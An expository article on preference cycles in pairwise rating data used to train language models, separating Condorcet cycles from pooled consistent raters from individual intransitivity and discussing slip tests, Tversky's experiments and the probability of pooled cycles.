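# Preference Cycles from Inconsistent Raters and from Pooled Consistent Raters

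## Two ways a preference cycle can arise

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two options, A and B, and picks the better one. Language model developers collect many such answers, usually by showing a person or another model two responses to the same prompt. The answers are transitive when they fit a single ranking, so that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In a preference cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so any ranking of the three contradicts at least one answer.

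A rater who compares three options in pairs and tosses a coin for every answer would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. There are three pairs with two possible answers each, which makes eight possible sets of answers. *Measurements of Rationality*, a psychological study of decision strategies, lists the six sets that obey transitivity, one for each possible ranking. The other two are cycles that run in opposite directions.

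A single rater may have cyclic preferences, or the cycle may appear only after pooling the answers of several people who disagree. Nicolas de Condorcet described the group version in a 1785 essay on majority decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates it with a group in which a third of the members rank the options x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, although each member's ranking is consistent.

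Psychologists took up the individual version in the twentieth century. Theorists wanted preferences to be transitive because a single scale of utility can't exist otherwise, a point that *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* credits to the psychologist Amos Tversky. The paper adds that experiments came much later than the logical arguments. The experimental results have been hard to interpret. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the study had identified intransitive people with an index that wasn't based on any model of how people choose, and they reclassified the same participants by two established criteria. *Extracting preference relations from data* reports a related caution from Regenwetter and colleagues, that people may violate transitivity less often than it first seems.

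Preference cycles matter in practice for language models because developers train on raters' comparisons. They fit a Bradley–Terry reward model, which gives each response one score and predicts how often raters prefer one response to another by applying a logistic function to the difference between their scores. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that does not score individual responses. It trains a model to predict which of any two responses will be preferred, then looks for a Nash policy, which is a probability distribution over responses that is preferred at least half the time, on average, to any other such distribution. The method is meant for preferences that one score per response cannot express, including cycles.

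### One matrix, three pools of raters

Suppose a developer collects many comparisons of three responses and calculates, for each pair, the share of all answers that favour the first response. The table of these shares is the pooled preference matrix. In the example below, each entry is the share of answers that prefer the row's response to the column's, and the diagonal entries are one half by convention.

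| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two thirds to one third. The margin (the share for the first option minus the share for the second) is 1/3 at every step of the cycle. Very different groups of raters could have produced these numbers.

Pool 1 is Condorcet's example. It has three consistent raters (or three equal camps of them) with the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. All but the B>C>A rater prefer A to B, all but the C>A>B rater prefer B to C, and all but the A>B>C rater prefer C to A, so the pooled preferences form a cycle with a 2/3 majority at each step. Munos and colleagues build the same pool from scores. Three imaginary people each score three responses, and each person's scores put the responses in a clear order, but the averaged preferences still form a cycle with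 2/3 at each step.

The camps need not be equal. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the matrix for arbitrary shares. The share preferring A to B is one minus the share of the camp that ranks B>C>A, and the other two steps work the same way. The cycle therefore persists as long as no camp makes up half or more of the raters. With camps of 40, 30 and 30 percent, in the order given above, the majorities are 70 percent for A over B, 70 percent for B over C and 60 percent for C over A.

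All raters in Pool 2 are alike. None has a ranking, and each answers every pair independently, agreeing with the cycle with probability 2/3. The share preferring A to B is therefore 2/3, as are the shares for the other two pairs in the cycle. A rater who answers all three pairs agrees with the cycle on all of them with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and disagrees on all of them, which produces the reverse cycle, with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. So one rater in three gives cyclic answers. The other two give answers that fit a ranking, even though they have none.

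Every rater in Pool 3 has cyclic preferences, and none of their answers involve chance. Two thirds of the raters always prefer A over B, B over C, and C over A. The remaining third always give the reverse answers. The share for A over B is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, and the shares for B over C and C over A are also 2/3.

Laying out the eight possible sets of answers shows how little the pools have in common.

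| One rater's three answers | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle forwards | 0 | 8/27 | 2/3 |
| A>B>C | 1/3 | 4/27 | 0 |
| B>C>A | 1/3 | 4/27 | 0 |
| C>A>B | 1/3 | 4/27 | 0 |
| A>C>B | 0 | 2/27 | 0 |
| B>A>C | 0 | 2/27 | 0 |
| C>B>A | 0 | 2/27 | 0 |
| Cycle backwards | 0 | 1/27 | 1/3 |

Pools 1 and 3 have no rows in common, but the rows in which A beats B add up to 2/3 in all three pools. These four rows are the forward cycle, A>B>C, C>A>B and A>C>B. The sum is 1/3 + 1/3 in Pool 1, 8/27 + 4/27 + 4/27 + 2/27 in Pool 2, and a single term of 2/3 in Pool 3.

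Other populations also produce this matrix. In an example from Munos and colleagues, each type of person cares about only one pair and is indifferent on the other two. With the options relabelled, one type always prefers A to B, another B to C, and the third C to A. Each share is then (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3, which is again 2/3. A blend of Pool 1 and Pool 3 in any proportion also has the same matrix, so the matrix is compatible with any fraction of consistent raters from none to all.

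A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so if every rater is consistent and every step has the same share, that share can be at most 2/3. If the shares had been 3/4, the matrix alone would have shown that some answers did not come from a fixed ranking. Shares of 2/3 or less don't show whether the raters are consistent.

### Losing track of who answered

The pools can be told apart only by knowing which answers came from the same rater, and the pooled matrix does not record this. Most training methods never use this information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on how alignment methods combine conflicting judgments. Its basic object of study is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers one response to another, and it notes that most of the methods it covers take only this probability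 as input.

The Bradley–Terry training loss does not use raters' identities. Each record in the dataset contains only a prompt, the winning response and the losing response. The loss adds one term per record, computed from the two responses' scores, so for a given pair, only the number of records favoring each response matters. A Nash policy also starts from the share of records favoring each response. The payoff between two policies is the average of these pooled preferences over the responses the policies produce.

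Neither method can therefore distinguish the three pools. With the same coverage of pairs, and apart from sampling noise, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to Pool 1 has the same scores as one fitted to Pool 3, and the Nash policy is also the same. Such methods treat disagreement among people with coherent views the same way as a population in which nobody has a coherent view.

That matters because the pools call for different treatment. In Pool 1 every rater has a favourite, so a developer who could serve each camp separately could give each its first choice. Separating the raters doesn't help in Pool 3, because whichever response a rater receives, that rater prefers another. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give this as a reason to exclude cyclic individuals from their analysis, arguing that a model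 could not be aligned to even one such person, let alone a group.

Keeping the raters' names in the dataset helps only if each rater answers more than one question. In all three pools, a single answer per rater on a randomly drawn pair agrees with the cycle two times in three. Halpern and colleagues report a parallel result for a single pair of responses: one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. They add that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of rater types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), however, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences from a mixed population do not identify the types in it, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. The two results rest on different assumptions about the raters and the data,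 but both imply that a developer should collect more than one isolated answer from each person.

### Slips, individual cycles and Condorcet cycles

The literature uses "cycle" for several different things. A circular triad is three answers by one rater that form a cycle. It may result from a slip, which is a chance answer against the rater's own ranking. For example, a tired rater who ranks A>B>C might click on C instead of A, and so answer A over B, B over C, and C over A. This rater would probably correct the mistake if asked again. If the same cycle recurs when the rater answers again, it is a systematic individual cycle, and Pool 3 consists entirely of these. Pool 2 doesn't fit neatly under "slip" or "systematic individual cycle". Its raters have no ranking to slip from, and any one set of their answers looks haphazard, but over enough repetitions each rater would give the answer that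 fits the cycle more often than not on every pair.

A pooled cycle is a cycle of majorities in the pooled matrix, whatever caused it. All three pools have one. From here on, a Condorcet cycle means a pooled cycle that comes from raters who are each consistent. Only Pool 1 has one. Slips can also cause a pooled cycle when there are few answers per pair, but if all raters share one ranking and slip less than half the time, collecting more answers will make the cycle disappear.

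Liu and colleagues define a Condorcet cycle more broadly, as any run of responses in which a majority prefers each to the next and the last to the first. This causes no problem in their setting, because they assume that every rater has a strict ranking. But in a real dataset, where nobody has checked that assumption, Pool 3 would also count as a Condorcet cycle. Halpern and colleagues introduce the term using internally consistent raters, and Pásztor and colleagues explain the name "Condorcet paradox" the same way. So a paper that reports Condorcet cycles in its data may have found disagreement among consistent raters, or only a cycle in the majority preferences of raters who may not be consistent.

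Some papers conflate the two causes without mentioning Condorcet. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cyclic patterns in "heterogeneous human feedback" and cites Tversky, who studied individuals, alongside Munos and colleagues, who modelled a population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists intransitivity and differences between raters as separate ways in which the Bradley–Terry model fails. But it explains intransitivity by different attributes dominating different comparisons, which is an explanation about a single rater, and then cites Munos and colleagues for the formal treatment. Munos and colleagues leave open whether individuals are intransitive, and point out that pooled preferences can be intransitive even if no individual's are.

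What people do to their data depends on which cause they assume. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large pipeline for curating preference data, treats cycles as inconsistent labels. The pipeline corrects these labels or gives them less weight when they contradict a reward model checked against human-verified answers. This is sensible when the labels are slips, but in Pool 1, "correcting" C over A would overrule two thirds of the raters, all of whom meant what they said. It is no safer to assume that raters are consistent and every cycle is honest disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human preference scores, and found that the typical rater was routinely inconsistent. That inconsistency was in how raters treated similar prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about cycles, but it is a reason not to assume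 that raters are consistent.

A method that works from the pooled matrix treats Pool 1's disagreement and Pool 2's noise the same way, either discarding both or responding to both. Before using a training method, anyone with cycles in a preference dataset therefore needs to know which cycles the method discards and which it acts on.

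## Checking a single rater for inconsistency

A developer can use individual raters' answers to tell the three pools apart if each rater judges every pair in a small set of options and later judges some of the pairs again. The developer counts the cycles in each rater's first round of answers. The repeated pairs show how often the rater changes an answer, which lets the developer work out how many cycles to expect from slips alone.

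Most preference datasets don't allow this check because a prompt with only two responses has no triples to examine. A developer has to collect larger sets of responses for some prompts. Five responses make ten pairs to compare, and seven make 21.

### Counting circular triads

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith found a way to count circular triads without looking at every triple. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply their count to language models, which a later section takes up, but the arithmetic is the same for people. In a triple that fits a ranking, exactly one option beats both of the others. In a circular triad, none does. An option that beats s others in the whole set beats both of its rivals in s(s−1)/2 triples. Adding up this number over all the options gives the triples that fit a ranking, and the rest are circular. For n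 options, where option i beats sᵢ others, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ−1)/2

The maximum value of T is n(n²−1)/24 when n is odd and n(n²−4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient of consistence is ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is this maximum. It equals 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible.

Suppose a rater judges all ten pairs of five options and gives these answers.

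| Option | Preferred to | Wins (s) | s(s−1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Five options form ten triads, and the last column adds up to 7, so 10 − 7 = 3 triads are circular. They are A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E. Five options can have at most 5 × 24/24 = 5 circular triads, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

Nine of the ten answers behind that poor score fit the ranking A>B>C>D>E, and the only exception is E over A. If the rater had reversed A and C instead, there would have been one circular triad and ζ would have been 0.8. Reversing A and B would have produced a different ranking with no circular triads. The count therefore depends on how far apart the misjudged options are, as well as on how often the rater contradicts a ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011)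 gives an extreme case with 102 options, where a single reversed answer creates either one cycle or 100, depending on which pair is reversed.

A rater who tosses a coin for every answer makes one triad in four circular on average, whatever the size of the set. With five options that is 2.5 triads, fewer than the rater above produced with one odd answer. The coin-tosser has a 12 percent chance of producing no circular triads, because 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers fit a ranking. With seven options the chance drops to about one in 400. Seven options are therefore better for testing one person. If only five are practical, the rater should judge several different sets.

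Values of ζ from sets of different sizes aren't comparable. The coin-tosser's average ζ is 0.5 with five options and 0.25 with ten, because the maximum in the formula grows at a different rate from the number of triads. The share of triads that are circular is easier to interpret, since the coin-tosser's average is always 25 percent. But at most half of the triads can be circular with five options and 40 percent with seven, and this maximum keeps falling towards 25 percent as the set grows, so in a large set even a rater with strongly cyclic preferences can't have a much higher share than the coin-tosser.

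If the rater has judged only some of the pairs, a developer can calculate the share of circular triads among the triples for which all three answers exist. Pokharel and colleagues show that this is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples when the pairs were chosen at random. However, this method discards a lot of data. If each pair has a 50% chance of being included, only about one triple in eight is complete.

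### The slip test

A consistent rater who ranks A>B>C, but gives the wrong answer on any pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs, can produce a circular triad in two ways. The rater may get only the A–C pair wrong, with probability e(1−e)², or get both of the other pairs wrong and A–C right, with probability e²(1−e). The total probability is e(1−e)[(1−e) + e] = e(1−e).

Suppose the same rater answers one of the questions twice. The two answers differ if exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2e(1−e). So for a rater who only slips, the share of circular triads is half the share of repeated answers that change. With an error rate of 0.1, 9 percent of triads are circular and 18 percent of repeated answers change. If a rater's share of circular triads is clearly more than half the share of changed answers, slips alone don't explain the circular triads.

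The raters from the previous section, each judging A, B and C, show how the comparison works.

| Rater | Circular triads | Repeated answers that change | Half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, slips with e = 0.1 | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| No preference, tosses a coin | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Pool 2 (follows the cycle with probability 2/3) | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Pool 3 (always gives the same cycle) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

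The test picks out the raters in Pools 2 and 3 but not the coin-tosser, whose numbers match those of a consistent rater with an error rate of one half. A rater with no preference can instead be identified by their repeat disagreement, which is close to 50 percent.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that repeats make up 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Each repeat should come after at least 20 other items, preferably in a different session. In the paper's cost example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and 5 percent repetition adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Twenty repeats are enough to spot a rater who answers at random, but too few for the slip test on one person. If the true disagreement is 18 percent, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 9 percentage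 points. Averaging over raters makes the estimate more precise, and is valid even when their error rates differ, because the two-to-one relation holds for each rater and therefore for the average.

The spacing of repeated questions matters because raters who remember an earlier answer may give it again. Their repeat disagreement then looks too low, and ordinary slips look like a systematic individual cycle. Fatigue has the opposite effect, making repeat disagreement look too high. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, cites fatigue and cost as reasons to check transitivity instead of repeating questions. But transitivity can't replace repetition. Pokharel and colleagues describe a procedure that picks a random ranking at the start of each run and answers every pair according to it. It never produces a circular triad, but its rankings from different runs are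 unrelated.

The test's weakest assumption is that the error rate is constant across pairs. People rarely confuse an excellent response with a terrible one, but they often hesitate between two that are nearly equal. Suppose the rater errs 20 percent of the time on each neighbouring pair, A–B and B–C, and 5 percent of the time on A–C. Then 7 percent of triads are circular, while half the average repeat disagreement is about 12 percent. Because of that gap, the test could miss a rater with a mildly cyclic preference. It can also wrongly flag a rater who only makes slips. If the rater errs 45 percent of the time on the neighbouring pairs, which is close to guessing, and never on A–C, 20 percent of triads are circular, while half the average repeat disagreement is 16.5 percent.

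The remedy is to repeat every pair in the triple and estimate an error rate for each. If the rater's answer to a pair changes in a share d of repeats, the error rate for that pair is e = (1 − √(1−2d))/2. With error rates a and b on the neighbouring pairs and c on the outer pair, slips should make a share (1−a)(1−b)c + ab(1−c) of the answer sets circular. This share never exceeds 25 percent if the rater is wrong at most half the time on every pair and least often on the outer one. Under those conditions, slips can't easily explain a well-measured share above 25 percent, whatever the exact error rates are.

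Even below that ceiling, slips may be a strained explanation. Regenwetter and colleagues mention a 1993 study by Sopher and Gigliotti that found no support for intransitive preferences, but only by allowing estimated error rates above 25 percent. They find error rates near one half unsatisfying as a theory. A person who gives the "wrong" answer almost half the time can hardly be said to hold the ranking.

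### Why a rater might really go in circles

A rater can produce a stable cycle by paying attention to different attributes in different comparisons. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a rule for choosing between job applicants in which the more intelligent one wins if the difference in test scores is large enough to trust, and otherwise the more experienced one wins. Suppose three applicants score 2, 3 and 4 on intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 on experience, and a difference of 1 in intelligence is too small to count. The first applicant beats the second, and the second beats the third, both on experience. But the third beats the first, because a difference of 2 in intelligence is large enough to count. A rater of model responses could produce the same kind of cycle by choosing the better-written response unless the other was clearly more accurate.

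Tversky tested the idea with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the payoff falling by 25 cents at each step. Expected value rose with the chance of winning. Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability would be harder to compare than differences in payoff. Tversky thought some people would choose the higher payoff when two gambles were adjacent and the better odds when they were far apart.

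He invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices leaned that way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student chose the higher payoff in 75 to 85 percent of trials on every adjacent pair, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble in only 15 percent. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and for five of them the violation was significant at the 5 percent level on Tversky's test. All the violations went in the predicted direction. With a low error rate, slips would mostly disappear in a majority over 20 repetitions. The direction of the violations wouldn't rule out slips by itself, because slips also favour one direction of the cycle, by nine to one when e is 0.1.

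These results don't measure how often such cycles occur in ordinary judgments, because Tversky selected the participants and designed the gambles to produce intransitivity. He said his question was whether it could be produced reliably, not whether people's preferences are transitive in general. The circular pattern was much less common when he widened the gaps in probability between the gambles. In a further group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles and six with the wider gaps.

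In a second experiment, participants chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected participants, 15 out of 36, and this time tailored the profiles to each person's threshold. Their majority choices were circular in 30.7 percent of triples, more than random choice would give. None of them had noticed the cycles. One student, when shown his own cycle, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere," but after hearing the threshold rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose. Asking raters to fix their cycles may therefore make a dataset more consistent without showing the developer how the raters were choosing.

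A rater can have cyclic preferences without ignoring any attribute. Tversky also considered people who compare two options attribute by attribute and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, such a rater's preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. If a big lead in accuracy counts for more or less than two leads half as big, some set of options can produce a cycle.

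Another way to compare attribute by attribute is to count how many favour each option. A person who prefers whichever response wins on more criteria is running a small election, and Condorcet's example can occur among the criteria. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show this happening with benchmark metrics. They treat each metric as a voter that ranks language models. On a formal logic test, three models had these results:

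| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower time and shorter output count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each metric ranks the models clearly and the voting has no noise, so a rater who chose the model that won on more metrics would produce the same cycle every time.

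Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects of the benchmark. A subject counts if any combination of three metrics yields a cycle among any three of the models, so a high count doesn't mean that cycles are common. In a separate test on sets of three models and three metrics, majority voting gave a transitive result 98.3 percent of the time, though most of the metrics in that test were variants of accuracy and tended to agree. With nine models and three metrics, the share fell to 80 percent. Conflicting criteria can easily produce a cycle somewhere in a large set, even though a randomly chosen triple usually has none. These results come from metrics rather than people, so they show what would follow if a rater counted criteria but don't show that raters do.

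This kind of cycle depends on the question the rater is asked. Amidei describes a rater who prefers one sentence to another because it is more grammatical, then chooses by fluency in the next comparison. The rater's preferences may be stable. The inconsistency comes from a vague instruction, such as to pick the better response overall, and asking about grammar and fluency separately fixes it.

Finally, a rater may be forced to pick an option despite having no preference. Repeating the comparison will usually reveal this, but letting raters declare a tie gives more direct evidence. Allowing ties also makes the transitivity check stricter. Amidei calculates that only 13 of the 27 possible patterns for three options are transitive when ties are allowed, so someone answering at random passes 48 percent of the time instead of 75 percent.

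### One person with several rankings

Tversky treated a person as preferring x to y if that person chose x more than half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this applies majority rule to one person's answers, so Condorcet's example can arise within a single person.

They illustrate the point with a student who lets his adviser choose where to meet. Over many weeks she prefers the alumni center (A) to the library (B) in 20 of 30 cases, the library to the coffee shop (C) in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop to the alumni center in 20 of 30. She always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, and her Monday, Wednesday and Friday classes are in different buildings. Her ranking is consistent on any given day but changes from day to day. The three days' rankings are A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, the same as those of the three camps in Pool 1.

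On this reading, an individual who seems to have circular preferences has the same structure as a group that disagrees. Each answer is sincere, and none is a mistake. The pattern a developer would see depends on when the questions are asked. If the adviser's location changed before every question, her answers would look like those of a Pool 2 rater, with a third of triads circular and 44 percent of repeats changed. If she answered all three pairs on one day, she would have no circular triads, and the 44 percent change rate would appear only in questions repeated on another day. It is therefore worth asking all the pairs in one sitting and repeating some in another.

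Some patterns of choice would contradict this idea. Suppose another adviser in the example chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce this. To match the first two rates, he would have to rank A above B and B above C together at least 80 percent of the time, so he would also choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. This limit is a case of the triangle inequality, which a later section uses to tell individual cycles from Condorcet cycles.

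Regenwetter and colleagues tested published data against the limit. Of 107 datasets that combined answers from many participants, 12 fell outside it, but only four did so by a statistically significant amount. A 5 percent test would flag about that many by chance. They report similar results for repeated answers by single individuals, including those in Tversky's study. They also note that Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's significance test in 1985 and found only one of his violations significant. A later Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues again supported Tversky's conclusion, but the models it compared did not include the mixture of rankings.

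A good fit shows only that consistent rankings could have produced the data, not that they did. Critics have objected that choice shares average over different patterns of answers and can hide real cycles. Pool 3, for instance, stays within the limit although every rater in it is cyclic. The objection applies especially to the group datasets, but also to single individuals if their answers to different pairs are never examined together.

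Newer experiments have also found cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox in which each lottery is more likely than the next to pay the larger amount, and the last is more likely to do so than the first. They report that cycles can be the most common pattern of answers, even after considering explanations based on noise and transitive preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, say that empirical studies regularly document violations of transitivity. Stable individual cycles probably do exist, at least for options designed to provoke them, but the reanalysis is a good reason not to infer them from majority choices alone.

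### Unstable ratings in two preference datasets

The work on gambles and lotteries provides little evidence about the people who rate language model outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues provide more direct evidence from PRISM, where people score model responses on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a prompt is. They used a language model's measure of similarity to find pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). The PRISM figure depends on how the pairs are chosen. It is 55 percent in an appendix that uses a much larger pool at the same similarity cutoff.

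Some of the PRISM items were exact repeats. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent cases of this kind by hand and attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference. Another 14 seemed to be opinions formed on the spot, where the score depended on which aspect of the response the person had in mind. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. In these 14 cases, the rater resembles the adviser with several rankings more than a careless rater.

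Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to test how inconsistent raters affect the results. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts of the same size. They report that dropping the raters with high values changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The paper's appendix describes a simulation with five raters per prompt, in which 17 verdicts changed when only the steadier half of the raters voted and 11 changed when only the other half did. It doesn't show how the 18.6 percent was calculated.

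The paper also says that filtering shifts the mean rating by 13.2 points, but that number is the difference between the two halves, with the steadier half rating prompts more harmful on average. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less steady one would move the overall mean by about half as much. Removing those raters may not be an improvement either, because a theme can contain both mild and appalling prompts, and a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have ratings that vary a lot.

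A single round of such ratings can't contain a circular triad, because one score per item always produces a ranking, possibly with ties. PRISM and PluriHarms instead offer evidence for the other half of the slip test, the rate at which people change their answers, which seems to be high. Screening raters in advance wouldn't have helped much, because age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in how steady the raters were.

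## How often consistent raters produce a cycle when pooled

Even if a developer keeps only the consistent raters, some of the pooled answers will contain cycles. How often to expect cycles depends on the number of raters and responses, how much the raters have in common, and whether the same people judged every pair.

### Finding the cycles

To search for pooled cycles, the developer finds which response in each pair more raters preferred and draws an arrow from that response to the other. If every pair has an arrow, checking the triples is enough, because Liu and colleagues prove that such a graph has a cycle of three if it has any cycle. Suppose the shortest cycle were A→B→C→D→A. There must be an arrow between B and D. If D beats B, then B→C→D→B is shorter, and if B beats D, then A→B→D→A is shorter. The same argument shortens any longer cycle. The formula that counts circular triads in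 one rater's answers also works here, with s as the number of responses that a response beats by majority.

Checking only triples can miss a cycle when pairs are tied or nobody has judged them. Four consistent raters can't produce a strict cycle of three, because its three steps need three votes each, or nine in all, and each rater can agree with at most two steps, which gives at most eight. But raters who rank A>B>C>D, B>C>D>A, C>D>A>B and D>A>B>C produce a cycle of four, with three votes to one at every step. A ties with C and B ties with D, so no triple contains a strict cycle. With an even number of raters or an incomplete set of pairs, the search has to include longer cycles.

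A cycle matters more if it involves the best responses. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, the responses divide into tiers. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and each tier is either a single response or a group with a cycle running through all its members. The top tier consists of the response with the most wins, every response that beats it, every response that beats one of those, and so on until no response outside the tier beats one inside it. If the top tier contains only one response, it is a Condorcet winner and all the cycles are in lower tiers.

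### Three options and random rankings

The usual starting assumption, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, is that each rater independently draws a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Three raters with six possible rankings each give 6³ = 216 combinations. The cycle A>B, B>C, C>A needs at least two of the three votes at each step, so it needs at least six votes in total. A consistent rater can cast at most two of these, so all three raters must cast exactly two, and each must disagree with a different step. This gives the three rankings of Pool 1, which can be assigned to the three raters in six ways. The reverse cycle adds another six, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6 percent. The same kind of count for five raters gives 540 of 7,776 combinations, or 6.9 percent.

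For a large group, the calculation depends on how one rater's answers are related. A random rater prefers A to B half the time and B to C half the time, but only one ranking in six has both. If the answers were independent, both would hold a quarter of the time. The covariance is 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12, and dividing by the variance of 1/4 gives a correlation of −1/3. With many raters, the vote totals for the three steps approximately follow a normal distribution with the same correlations. The chance that all three totals exceed half is

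1/8 + 3 arcsin(−1/3)/(4π) ≈ 0.044

and doubling it to include the reverse cycle gives 8.8 percent. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, trace the explicit formula for three options back to Guilbaud in 1952.

Adding more raters doesn't remove these cycles, because a group with random rankings has no overall preference. Caizergues and colleagues also study the Mallows model, in which raters lean towards a reference ranking, and other rankings are less likely the more swaps of neighbouring options they need to match it. The reference ranking's top option then becomes the Condorcet winner with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows, however weak the leaning is.

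However, *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that cycles become much more likely when all the pairwise votes are nearly tied. In the normal approximation, the probability density is almost flat near a three-way tie, so the eight possible combinations of pairwise winners are about equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so the rate is about 25 percent, the same as for a rater who tosses coins, even though every rater is consistent. A developer who sends raters only the hardest comparisons should expect more cycles for this reason alone.

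### Many responses to one prompt

Elections usually have few candidates and many voters, but a language model can write any number of responses for a small panel of raters. Liu and colleagues therefore fix the number of raters, at three or more, and let the number of responses n grow. They prove that when rankings are uniformly random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one exponentially fast.

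The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. A random ranking orders each group independently of the others, so with three raters the chance that no group forms a cycle is 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups. 100 responses give 33 groups, so the chance of a cycle is at least about 85 percent. The real figure is higher because the proof ignores every triple that mixes responses from different groups.

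Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down by drawing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, which excludes responses that are far worse than the rest. The chance of a cycle still approaches one exponentially, but at a rate that now depends on the limits and the number of raters. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound in the proof reaches 50 percent at about 29,000 responses for three raters and about 17 million for five. The true chance is higher than the bound, but the theorem gives no useful estimate for the four or five responses that a rater typically compares.

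A rater drawn from the Luce model prefers one response to another with a probability equal to the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If the weights differ, the population as a whole favours the heavier response in every pair, so it has no cycle. For a fixed set of responses, cycles in a panel's answers therefore disappear as more raters join. A cycle among three or five raters is sampling error if they represent a larger population, but a real disagreement if they are the only people who matter. Liu and colleagues use the theorem to argue that reward models can't capture human preferences, which a later section examines.

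A cycle among many responses can also leave the best one unaffected. As the number of responses n grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls much more slowly than the chance of avoiding cycles. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the exact rate for uniformly random rankings and an odd number of raters. With three raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many responses. Liu and colleagues show that the Luce model gives the same rate apart from logarithmic factors.

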